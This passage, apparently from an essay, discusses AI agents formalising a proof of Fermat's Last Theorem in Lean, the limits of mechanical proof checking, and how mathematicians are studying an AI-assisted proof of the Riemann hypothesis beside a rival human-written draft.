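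Checking an enormous proof can also be divided among many workers. In August a team of Claude agents working in parallel translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. Anthropic says the agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements and proved them, while humans wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The agents had to work out many of the pieces themselves, but mathematicians had known how the proof goes since the 1990s.

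Lean can check each step of a proof without requiring an understanding of what the theorem is about, which is as far as the division of work can go. People still have to make sure that the theorem written in Lean is the one they care about, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, but they can do that without reading the proof. No such checker exists for choosing a research direction, because nobody can express in Lean that a question is worth five years of work.

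Thurston thought that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. In 1976 a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any map. He believed the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with whether the proof was right. Mathematicians now have the same difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis, and Williams expects them to spend months searching Alpöge's proof for ideas. They are also working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, they may learn more from it than from the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof.
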